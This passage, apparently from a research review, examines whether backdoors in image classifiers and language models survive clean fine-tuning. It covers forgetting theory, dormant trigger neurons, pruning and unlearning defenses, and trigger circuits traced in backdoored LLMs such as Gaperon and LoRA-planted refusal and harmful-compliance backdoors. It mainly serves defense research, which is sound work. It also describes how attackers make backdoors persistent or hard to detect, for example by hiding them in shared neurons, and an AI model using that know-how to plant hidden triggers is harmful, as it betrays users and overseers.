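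However, an angle close to 90 degrees between the clean and triggered gradients is weak evidence that a backdoor will survive, unless one also knows the gradients' lengths and the backdoor's margin. Suppose the trigger unit outputs 20 instead of 2, and its outgoing weight is −0.2 instead of −2. The triggered output is still −3, but the triggered gradient is now (1, 20), and the cosine falls to 0.05, so the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Clean training still raises the triggered output by 4 and defeats the attack, because the triggered gradient is now about nine times longer.

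### The layers that forget

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the part of a network where forgetting happens. They trained three types of image classifier on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then on the other five. The second task changed the internal representations in the layers near the output much more than in the layers near the input. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. When the researchers reset the later layers to their values from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose significantly. Resetting the same number of early layers helped much less. (The 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues cites this finding the wrong way round.)

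If backdoors behave similarly, clean fine-tuning should mostly change how the later layers respond to the trigger and leave in place the early features that detect it. Any loss of the backdoor behavior would then be at least partly suppression rather than erasure.

Ramasesh and colleagues also found that the first task can determine how similarly a network represents the second. When a network had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, a second task with objects caused less forgetting than one with animals. When the first task had two classes of animals and two of objects, a second task with objects did more damage to the object classes than to the animal classes. Their explanation is that the first network had not been trained to represent animals and objects differently, so training on animals interfered with features it had already learned. The four-class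 network had learned to separate the two groups, so training on objects interfered less with the animal classes.

They tested this by adding a third category, "other", to the first task and filling it with assorted images from the remaining classes. This encouraged the network to give unfamiliar images their own representations and reduced later forgetting. Backdoor training is similar because it usually includes both ordinary inputs with ordinary answers and triggered inputs with the attacker's answer. The network has to distinguish the two kinds of input to fit both, so a backdoor may start out better protected from forgetting than a typical task A.

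### Updates along sensitive directions

In large networks, unrelated tasks may interfere more than the teacher-student model suggests. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the directions in weight space along which the loss on task A curves upwards most steeply. Nearly 10% of the new-task update, measured by squared length, lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% for a random update.

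The alignment appeared in several architectures, and even when task A was classifying images and task B was judging the sentiment of text. To connect it to forgetting, Peng and colleagues assume that training on A ended at a minimum of A's loss. The increase in that loss is then approximately

½ α ‖Δθ‖² h,

where Δθ is the change in the weights, h is the average curvature over random directions, and α is the alignment. A random update has an α of 1, whereas the measured values were around 1,000. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

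They trace the alignment to the weight matrices that training on A leaves behind, which are close to low-rank and transmit only a few directions strongly. Because inputs pass forward through these matrices and errors pass back, the gradients for B and the sensitive directions of A are concentrated in the same small subspace. The derivation covers only the first training step on B in deep linear networks, with B's inputs being random rotations of A's. It predicts that alignment jumps when a network goes from one layer to two, which their experiments confirmed.

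An intervention supports the causal link. Some continual-learning methods remove the parts of each update that would disturb earlier tasks' inputs, which reduced α from about 1,000 to about 100. Peng and colleagues added a similar correction for the backward pass, which reduced α further. In one version of a ten-task image benchmark, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement came from the direction of the updates, since they did not become smaller.

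This matters for backdoors that start at a minimum of their loss, where the gradient overlap is zero and only the second-order term from the previous section can weaken them. If the alignment extends to triggered behavior, that term could be about a thousand times larger than for a random update of the same size, and clean training could weaken a backdoor despite the zero overlap.

The alignment should affect some backdoors more than others. A backdoor that slightly shifts features used by ordinary inputs depends on the same matrices as the clean gradient, so it should be exposed to the alignment. A backdoor that runs through fully dormant ReLUs should be largely protected from it. Peng and colleagues did not study backdoors, but they expect that nonlinear units may hinder the alignment, since the directions these units transmit depend on the input. A direct test would compute α from the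 curvature of the backdoor loss and an update from clean fine-tuning.

### Where the comparison with backdoors breaks down

In the teacher-student model, the two tasks have the same kind of input but separate output heads, so training on task B cannot change task A's head. With a backdoor, the inputs differ because some contain a trigger, but both behaviors use the same output weights. Clean training can therefore change the output weights that the backdoor uses.

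The inputs also overlap more than those of two unrelated tasks, because a triggered input normally contains a complete ordinary input. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the output on an ordinary input x, and write the gradient on the same input with the trigger δ as φ(x) + d. For a clean step with learning rate η, the kernel formula gives

Δf(x ⊕ δ) = Δf(x) − η Σ_s (d · φ(x_s)) e_s,

where the sum runs over clean examples x_s with errors e_s. If d is perpendicular to every clean gradient, the sum is zero, and the triggered output moves by exactly as much as the ordinary output. Clean training then preserves the difference f(x ⊕ δ) − f(x), which is the trigger's contribution. In the two-unit network this difference was −4 both before and after clean training, although the attack had stopped working.

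The prediction that learning one task leaves unrelated tasks intact applies to the trigger's contribution to the model's output, while the attack success rate depends on the whole output. Gu and colleagues' street-sign classifier is consistent with this, since the trigger still disrupted its answers after retraining on Swedish signs.

The timing also differs, because an attacker who poisons a dataset usually trains the backdoor and the clean task together. The weights therefore already suit both when fine-tuning begins. If fine-tuning repeats the clean task, the network already performs it well, so there is little error to correct. Fine-tuning on a new task is closer to the standard A-then-B experiment.

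### Removing a backdoor by causing forgetting

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the theory to ask what training would make a network forget a backdoor and nothing else. They treat the model's training history as a clean task, then a backdoor task, then an unlearning task. They consider unlearning complete if the final model behaves the same on both clean and triggered inputs as a model that never had the backdoor.

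One derivation, which assumes fixed gradients, implies that the unlearning task should act along the same directions in weight space as the backdoor task but with the opposite effect, and should be perpendicular to the clean task. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not meet these conditions. If the clean and backdoor tasks are perpendicular to each other, clean data barely moves the weights in the direction that would remove the backdoor.

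Their theory also assumes that the order of the clean and backdoor tasks can be swapped. To check this, they trained an image classifier for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) mainly on poisoned pictures, then for 80 epochs on clean pictures plus 1% of the poisoned ones, about 50. The attack success rate stayed stable throughout the second stage. They kept some poisoned pictures because the two tasks share an output layer and they considered complete separation impractical, and they regard so few as negligible. Their later results make this doubtful. In a model treated with an earlier defense, retraining with just five poisoned pictures raised the success rate of the same type of attack from 3% to 97%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a backdoor survives 80 epochs of purely clean training.

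A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Zhu and colleagues create substitutes for triggered inputs. Their method alters an ordinary picture until the backdoored model gives it the attacker's label, in a way meant to preserve the picture's main content, and then trains the model to label the altered picture correctly. Across eight attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the version that doesn't require knowing the attacker's label reduced the average attack success rate from 99.6% to 1.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89.9% to 85.6%.

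They also tried to revive the backdoors by retraining the cleaned models on one to five poisoned pictures and a few clean ones. Over ten attacks, the average success rate rose back to 12% with the new method, compared with 78% for shared adversarial unlearning, an earlier defense. Training on real triggered pictures with correct labels, which is close to the ideal unlearning task, gave 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new method did less well, with 32% compared with 4% for training on real triggered pictures. These results suggest that training directly against the triggered response removes more of the mechanism than earlier defenses do. The comparison didn't include plain clean fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much better the new method is than that.

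The method reduces clean accuracy more when the backdoor and the clean task share features. Zhu and colleagues designed attacks that made the features of triggered pictures resemble those of ordinary pictures in the attacker's chosen class. Unlearning still reduced the attacks' average success rate to about 6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 75% because the directions that removed the backdoor were no longer perpendicular to those used for the clean task.

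## Dormant neurons in backdoored image and speech classifiers

The idea that training on clean data leaves a backdoor's parameters unchanged began with visualizations of neuron activations. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored street-sign network and averaged the activations in its last convolutional layer, separately for clean images and images with the trigger. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter's output counts here as one neuron or a group of them. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the rest.

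In a simpler network that classified handwritten digits, some filters in the first layer seemed to specialize in detecting the trigger, a bright pixel or small pattern in one corner. The street-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may use several layers to detect the trigger.

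A neuron can fire along with the trigger without causing the wrong answer. For example, a neuron that detects yellow will respond to a yellow sticker in any network, even if it has no effect on the output. To test whether the three groups mattered, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them by a constant, then retrained the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell from 61.6% without the change to 45.1% with a constant of 20 and 30.8% with a constant of 100, so these neurons do influence the output. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which suggests that the neurons were slightly active on clean pictures or close to switching on. The 25% loss that they report as their main result appears to come from the network with a constant of 20. The unmodified network lost 13 percentage points.

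The Swedish experiment can't show that clean training leaves these neurons intact, because the retraining didn't update them. It kept all the convolutional layers fixed and trained only the three layers after them, from scratch. The neurons therefore still fired at the trigger afterwards. The new layers were trained only on clean signs, so they had presumably never learned to ignore that signal.

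### Removing neurons in order of clean activity

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, looked for the same pattern in other networks. They reproduced three attacks:

- A face recognizer identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person.
- A speech recognizer heard each spoken digit as the next one up when a noise pattern was present.
- A traffic-sign detector misread any sign with a Post-it note on it.

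The face and speech networks also had neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Liu and colleagues then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the least active on clean inputs, and measured the networks' behavior on both kinds of input as they went.

The removals fell into roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, and removing them changed nothing. The next neurons responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them sharply reduced the attack success rate while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. The last phase removed neurons that the network used to classify clean inputs, so clean accuracy fell too. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, so these networks had a lot of spare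 capacity.

Removing neurons gives better causal evidence than recording their activity, because it shows that the backdoor depends on something in the removed group. It does not show that every neuron in the group matters, or that the group contains the whole mechanism. When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a four-point loss of accuracy on clean inputs, the speech attack still worked 13% of the time and the traffic-sign attack 35%.

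A neuron that the backdoor needs may still play no part in helping it survive fine-tuning. Showing that the neuron does play a part requires evidence that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged and that the backdoor would have failed if those weights had changed. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy of the network with the trigger neurons frozen and another with only those neurons free to change, then compare the attack success rates.

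### Fine-tuning without removing anything

Liu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is a weak defense because the trigger neurons are dormant on clean inputs, so gradient descent leaves their weights unchanged. They tested fine-tuning alone, pruning alone and the two together.

| Attack success rate | Before | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
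| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign result fits the explanation, the speech result fits it in part, and the face result contradicts it. All three networks had dormant trigger neurons, so all three backdoors should have survived fine-tuning if the explanation were right. But fine-tuning reduced the face attack's success rate from 100% to 0% with no change in clean accuracy.

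The pruning results suggest that dormancy is not the main protection against fine-tuning. Pruning removed the face backdoor completely, so that backdoor depended most clearly on neurons with little activity on clean inputs, yet fine-tuning removed it most easily. The traffic-sign backdoor relied on such neurons least, judging by what was left after pruning, and it survived fine-tuning best. However, three networks are too few to establish a trend, and these differ in architecture, data and type of attack.

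The face result has several possible explanations. Liu and colleagues plotted average activations, so the trigger neurons may have been active on some clean pictures. The dataset contained pictures of 1,283 people, and a neuron that detects sunglasses might respond to some faces with dark eyes or heavy shadows. Fine-tuning could then have changed that neuron's weights directly. It could also have changed the earlier layers that supply the neuron's input. Or it could have strengthened the response to the face itself until that outweighed the response to the sunglasses, which would suppress the backdoor without erasing it.

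The traffic-sign figure may also exaggerate how well that backdoor survived. The face attack succeeds only if the network classifies the input as one particular person, whereas any wrong answer counts as a success on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's task much easier. A damaged backdoor that still causes errors but no longer produces the chosen identity would score zero on the face test and could still score highly on traffic signs.

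### Making both behaviors use the same neurons

If dormancy protects a backdoor, moving the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate should make it easier to remove with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues built such networks to defeat the pruning defense. They trained a network on clean data, removed its dormant neurons, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then put the removed ones back as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs now activated the same small set of neurons, between 3% and 15% of the last convolutional layer in the speech and traffic-sign networks. Pruning no longer worked, and in the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack began to fail.

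Fine-tuning worked better on the traffic-sign backdoor when the backdoor shared neurons with the clean task. It cut the attack success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%, whereas it cut the ordinary version's rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%. But the speech backdoor survived slightly better than its ordinary version, with its success rate falling from 78% to 52% instead of from 77% to 43.5%. The face backdoor's success rate fell to zero in both versions, so that comparison can't show a difference. Only one of the three comparisons therefore supports the prediction. The speech difference is small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

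Clean training may not remove a backdoor even when the backdoor shares neurons with normal behavior. The shared weights receive a gradient, but it may point in a direction that leaves the triggered response intact. As Liu and colleagues note, a ReLU neuron can encode the trigger by how strongly it fires. For example, an output of 1 might mean an ordinary sign and an output of 10 a sign with a sticker. Fine-tuning could change the network's response to outputs near 1 while barely affecting its response to 10. Unlike a count of shared neurons, the gradient overlap takes this into account.

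### Large weights and small gradients

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tracked how fine-tuning affects individual neurons. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, then fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

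For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, Zhu and colleagues measured how much its activation changed when they added the trigger. Activations tended to change more in neurons with a larger weight norm (the overall size of a neuron's weights). They conclude that these large-norm neurons contribute most to the backdoor, and that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes their norms. They judge contribution by activation, so their evidence has the same limitation as Gu and colleagues' pictures. The weights could also have changed direction while their norms stayed nearly constant.

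Zhu and colleagues' gradient measurements are more of a problem for the idea that dormancy protects the backdoor. If it did, the neurons that respond strongly to the trigger should have received noticeably less gradient than the others. In the first batch of fine-tuning, however, the gradients were small for all 512 neurons in the layer, and no smaller for the trigger neurons. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the backdoor survives because the network already fits the clean data, which leaves little error to correct and so keeps all the gradients small.

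The proposed defense, FT-SAM, fits this view. At each step, it shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss on clean data, with larger shifts for larger weights. This creates an error even where the network had none. FT-SAM then computes the gradient at the shifted point and uses it to update the original weights. Under FT-SAM, neurons that responded more to the trigger received larger gradients, and those with large norms shrank the most. Across ten attacks, FT-SAM reduced the average success rate from 95.7% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. FT-SAM changes many other weights too, so the result does not prove that shrinking the large-norm neurons removed the backdoors.

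Large weights are a common but not universal sign of a backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from models backdoored by six attacks and measured how much each removal raised the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters of equal importance to the clean task. But some attacks, including DFST and LIRA, can leave backdoor filters with norms so small that the filters are hard to tell apart from ones that do nothing.

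### Hand-edited and trained backdoors

An attacker can also install a backdoor by choosing neurons in a finished network and changing their weights by hand. Placing the backdoor in neurons the clean task doesn't need may not be enough to make it last. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared hand-edited backdoors with trained ones by fine-tuning classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The hand-edited backdoors were gone after one epoch, while the trained ones faded slowly.

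The comparison doesn't show why. Training on many poisoned pictures may give the backdoor response a large margin and spread it over more weights, so that small weight changes barely weaken it. A hand edit may work only while the surrounding weights keep their exact values. The hand-edited backdoors may also have been weaker to begin with. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the best hand-edited network classified 19.6% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 10.1% for the best network backdoored through training. Its clean accuracy was also lower (77.0% versus 81.2%), which would leave more error for fine-tuning to correct.

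Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a third type of backdoor, whose trigger detector used fixed operations with no trainable weights. It survived fine-tuning and even retraining from scratch, but only if the detector did not activate on clean data. When clean images did activate it, the trainable layers could learn to cancel its effect. This is good evidence for one part of the dormancy account, that training on clean data can counteract a trigger signal if the signal sometimes appears in that data. It also shows that a fixed detector does not by itself protect the backdoor.

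### Other attacks and architectures

The three phases that Liu and colleagues saw do not appear in every network. Zhu and colleagues applied the same kind of pruning to CIFAR-10 classifiers with residual connections, which let information skip past layers. Pruning alone left nearly all the backdoors working, even though it lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points. The results for six of the attacks show how the effects of pruning and fine-tuning differ.

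| Attack success rate | Before | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 93.8% | 1.7% | 97.2% | 0.8% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 98.9% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Blended (faint second picture) | 97.7% | 82.2% | 99.3% | 8.3% |
| SSBA (a different trigger for each picture) | 97.1% | 90.0% | 98.5% | 20.3% |
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | 99.1% | 93.9% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
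| CLA (poisoned pictures keep correct labels) | 99.9% | 10.8% | 99.7% | 78.7% |

BadNets and WaNet are among the easiest backdoors to remove by fine-tuning. BadNets led to the dormant-neuron explanation, while the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites WaNet as an example of a backdoor that alters features across many layers. Whether a backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons therefore doesn't predict whether it survives fine-tuning in these cases.

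Pruning alone didn't remove the Blended, SSBA and LF backdoors, but it made fine-tuning much more effective against them. This is probably because pruning damaged performance on the clean task, so fine-tuning had errors to correct, and the resulting updates also disrupted the backdoors. That is consistent with the view that a lack of error had protected the backdoors from fine-tuning. CLA was an exception and survived much better with pruning than without.

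Results like these can depend heavily on how the network was trained. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran the BadNets attack in two setups. With the standard pipeline of BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 networks. In their own setup, which had a slightly different architecture and a poisoning rate of 5% instead of 10%, it did so in only 1 of 8. Because both setups used the same attack, the type of trigger alone cannot explain the difference.

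Xu and colleagues also found that BackdoorBench's default settings for WaNet and two other attacks end training before the learning rate drops. The resulting networks are less accurate, and fine-tuning tends to improve them. Zhu and colleagues used the benchmark's default attack settings, so WaNet may have been weak in their results partly because training was unfinished.

Other tests of dormancy also give mixed results. When Li and colleagues removed individual filters, some removals hurt both the clean task and the backdoor, so the two often share filters even when nobody has forced them to. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 attacks and found that existing ones leave prominent backdoor neurons, but that an attacker can also spread a backdoor throughout a network. Backdoors in image classifiers are therefore often concentrated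 in particular neurons, but they don't have to be.

Pruning works less well in some other kinds of model. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested it on a model that generates molecules. Removing the 30% of neurons least active on clean data and then fine-tuning for five epochs left the attack success rate at 54% and reduced the share of valid molecules from 97% to 86%. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, using poisoned examples that kept their correct labels. Pruning the least active neurons didn't reliably remove the backdoor, which the paper attributes to the trigger using neurons that the network also uses for normal inputs. The pruning result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't directly show which neurons carry the trigger.

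In transformers, a single neuron may be the wrong thing to look for, because these networks often represent a feature as a direction across many neurons. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, estimated such a direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations on triggered pictures and on the same pictures without the trigger. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the model's main internal state with

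W_new = W − r rᵀ W,

which stops the matrix from writing anything along r. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The Blended attack on one dataset was the only exception to the near-complete removal.

This is strong causal evidence that the backdoor depends on a direction that the clean task hardly needs, which can be true even if no neuron is dormant. Clean training could still change the weights that write to that direction, because those weights also affect other directions that clean inputs use. Karayalçin and colleagues removed the direction by editing the weights with full knowledge of the trigger, so their result doesn't show whether fine-tuning on clean data would have left it in place.

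## Trigger circuits inside language models

Some backdoored image classifiers have dormant neurons that respond only to the trigger, but a backdoored language model may have no such neurons. Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. A direction in that stream can therefore carry a trigger's effect without a dedicated neuron, as in the vision transformers described earlier.

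Whether fine-tuning on clean data can change a backdoor depends on whether triggered and ordinary inputs use the same components and the same directions within those components.

### Copying activations between runs

The main tool for tracing a backdoor is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a prompt containing the trigger and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on a control prompt, which has something else in place of the trigger, and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the backdoor behavior appears, that component carries information about the trigger. Copying the component's activation from the control run into the triggered run shows whether the behavior depends on that component.

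Three studies from 2026 examined Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaperon* that one sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The developers scattered 25,600 examples of each trigger through pretraining and trained the models on each one once. The triggers worked on about 90% of test documents in the smallest model and 98% to 99% in the two larger ones. These success rates aren't evidence of persistence in the sense used here, because the poisoned examples were spread throughout training.

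### Heads that carry the output language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use the heads that normally carry the output language. They studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. To find the trigger heads, they added either the real trigger or a fake Latin one to 1,000 English passages. They then patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. To find the language heads, they compared trigger-free passages in each language with the same passages in English.

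The Jaccard index of the top ten heads from each set, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The expected index for two random sets is below 0.01. Many of the same heads also carried information about Italian and Spanish, which had no planted triggers, so the backdoors did not create these heads.

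The head with the strongest overlap also produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between its average outputs for French and German was closer to zero.

Removing the shared heads had less consistent effects. It made German text harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German, but it had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The French backdoor in those models therefore does not seem to need the shared heads, even though the heads can push the output towards French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive training on French gave these models redundant ways to produce it.

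Some overlap is also likely in any backdoor of this kind, because the model has to raise the scores of French words to produce French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlap for French was in layers 27 and 30 of 32, near the output. The trigger representation formed much earlier, within the first quarter of the network, so the overlap is little evidence of how the model recognizes the trigger.

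### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. (Lasnier is also a co-author.) They measured D, the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones, and defined a component's causal share as

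(D_patched − D_control) / (D_triggered − D_control).

D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 in the control runs, so patching a component with a share of 62% raises D from −0.9 to about 3. The shares of different components don't have to add up to 100%, because the components interact.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the residual stream of the last one. No head contributed more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together contributed 20% to 25%. Scrambling the nine tokens mostly destroyed the effect, but reordering the trigger's three words usually didn't. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and reversing the words worked 70% of the time. Recognition therefore seems to be spread over many heads, with no single detector that clean training could either destroy or leave untouched.

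The signal stays in the last token's residual stream through the middle layers. Replacing that stream with a control version at any layer removed nearly all of the effect. Yet simple classifiers trained to distinguish French from English activations labeled the triggered text as English for much of this stretch, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal lies along a direction orthogonal to the one that normally represents language.

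The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French output, with a causal share of 62% to 63%. Attention in layer 17 had a causal share of about 22%, but this varied widely between prompts, and switching that attention off did not reliably stop the backdoor.

The evidence that the signal matters in the middle layers is stronger than the evidence that it is orthogonal to the ordinary language direction. Kulumba and colleagues estimated that direction by averaging the difference between the French and English versions of 30 sentences. After layer 5, these differences no longer agreed well enough to define a stable direction. The classifiers' failure shows that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French, which is a weaker claim than orthogonality.

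### Shared components and separate directions

The two studies are compatible because one component can process many directions. The trigger signal can cross the middle layers in a form that doesn't resemble French, and components near the output can turn both that signal and an ordinary French context into French words. The late heads that Lasnier and colleagues found come after the layers where the language classifiers fail, which fits this account.

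The studies differ on how much those heads matter. In the second, the last MLP and the attention in layer 17 have a combined share of about 84%, which leaves little for heads in layers 27 and 30. But the studies used different control prompts and scored the output differently, so their rankings are not directly comparable.

A short calculation shows what sharing a component means for clean training. Let W be a weight matrix inside it and h the activation that enters, so the output is Wh. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δhᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the output. If a clean example has h_c and δ_c, and a triggered example has h_t and δ_t, this matrix contributes

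(δ_c · δ_t)(h_c · h_t)

to the gradient overlap. The contribution is zero if the two inputs are perpendicular, even when clean data changes W a lot. It is also zero if the two output gradients are perpendicular. A count of shared heads therefore can't tell us whether clean training will weaken a backdoor.

As in the two-unit network, clean training can defeat an attack without changing the trigger's contribution. Let s be the part of h_t that the trigger adds. Clean training leaves W's response to s unchanged if s is perpendicular to every clean activation. This is a much stronger condition than being perpendicular to the language direction. For example, suppose the first coordinate represents language and the second topic. If h_c = (1, 2) and s = (0, 3), then s is perpendicular to the language axis, but h_c · s = 6, so clean training can still change W's response to s.

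Near the output, where the trigger and ordinary French use similar directions, the effect of fine-tuning depends on the language of the developer's data. Training on French text raises the scores the model gives French words, which can strengthen the backdoor's last stage. Training on English text lowers those scores, but only weakly if the model already gives French words almost no probability after an English prompt. Sharing components with a useful ability could therefore protect a backdoor, since a developer who keeps the model's French working also preserves the components the backdoor needs. Fine-tuning that makes the model stop writing French, as happened to the bilingual model described earlier, might also stop the backdoor while leaving trigger recognition intact.

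### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the trigger's directions in the two smaller Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The team searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text.

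In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, such features appeared in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the best ones identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Removing the attention or MLP features had little effect on the language switch. But removing selected features from the residual stream reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3% and, in a separate test, the share of German ones from 92% to zero. Adding a French feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time, but the same procedure almost never produced German.

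The features in the last layer mostly reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined. Removing the selected French features there did not suppress the backdoor, and the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%.

The residual-stream features distinguish triggered prompts from a broad sample of text, so they are better evidence for separate directions than the language classifiers are. They resemble dormant neurons, but each is a direction in the residual stream, which every input uses. Some features in the 8-billion-parameter model responded to both triggers, so part of the detection is not specific to French or German.

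However, the gradient on clean text may not be zero even when the feature is inactive. The autoencoder sets small values to zero, so clean text may still have a small component along the feature's direction, and an optimizer such as Adam can amplify a small but consistent gradient. The clearest results also came from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained triggers. With the ordinary pretraining mixture, in which about 0.02% did, the most effective removal at layer 15 lowered the French rate by 38 percentage points and the German rate by only 5.

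### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Many persistence experiments use backdoors added to a finished model, and these may work differently. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to plant three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One made the model mislabel news stories, one made it refuse every request, and one made it comply with harmful requests.

They copied each head's average output on triggered prompts into runs on clean prompts and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the backdoor response. They then removed the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total. In another test, they summed those heads' average outputs into a single direction and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer. The last column gives the result at the layer where the subtraction worked best.

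| Attack success rate | Before | 32 heads removed | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong news label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong news label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%, but the reduction was that large in only two of the six cases. Subtracting the direction usually worked better, which again suggests that directions describe these backdoors more accurately than lists of components do.

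Even the lower rates overstate how well the refusal backdoor was suppressed. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* replicated that case and found that many Llama-2 responses counted as successful removals were still refusals in slightly different words. When the replication measured whether the model gave good answers again, the success rate for removing heads fell from about 30% to 1%. For subtracting the direction, it fell from 95% to 46% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 28% in Qwen2.5.

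Removing heads also made the models worse on ordinary prompts, and this happened before or just as the removal began to help on triggered prompts. So these heads also help process ordinary prompts, and training on clean data would produce gradients for them.

The training method affects how concentrated a backdoor is. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with a sparse version that uses only a few of its learned directions at a time. Removing the identified circuit from the sparse version stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts. Ordinary LoRA matched this only when it adapted all the layers. Even then, the circuits often covered more than half of the added weights and were no more specific than a random set, because the backdoor was stored redundantly. The location of backdoors also varies. *Analyzing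 And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* found that early-layer MLPs mattered most, together with the step that first turns tokens into numbers.

### Fine-tuning after the circuit has been found

Neither the three Gaperon studies nor *Backdoor Attribution* fine-tuned the model after mapping its circuit, so their maps only indirectly help explain why backdoors persist. The maps suggest which weights fine-tuning on clean data could change, but not whether the backdoor would survive.

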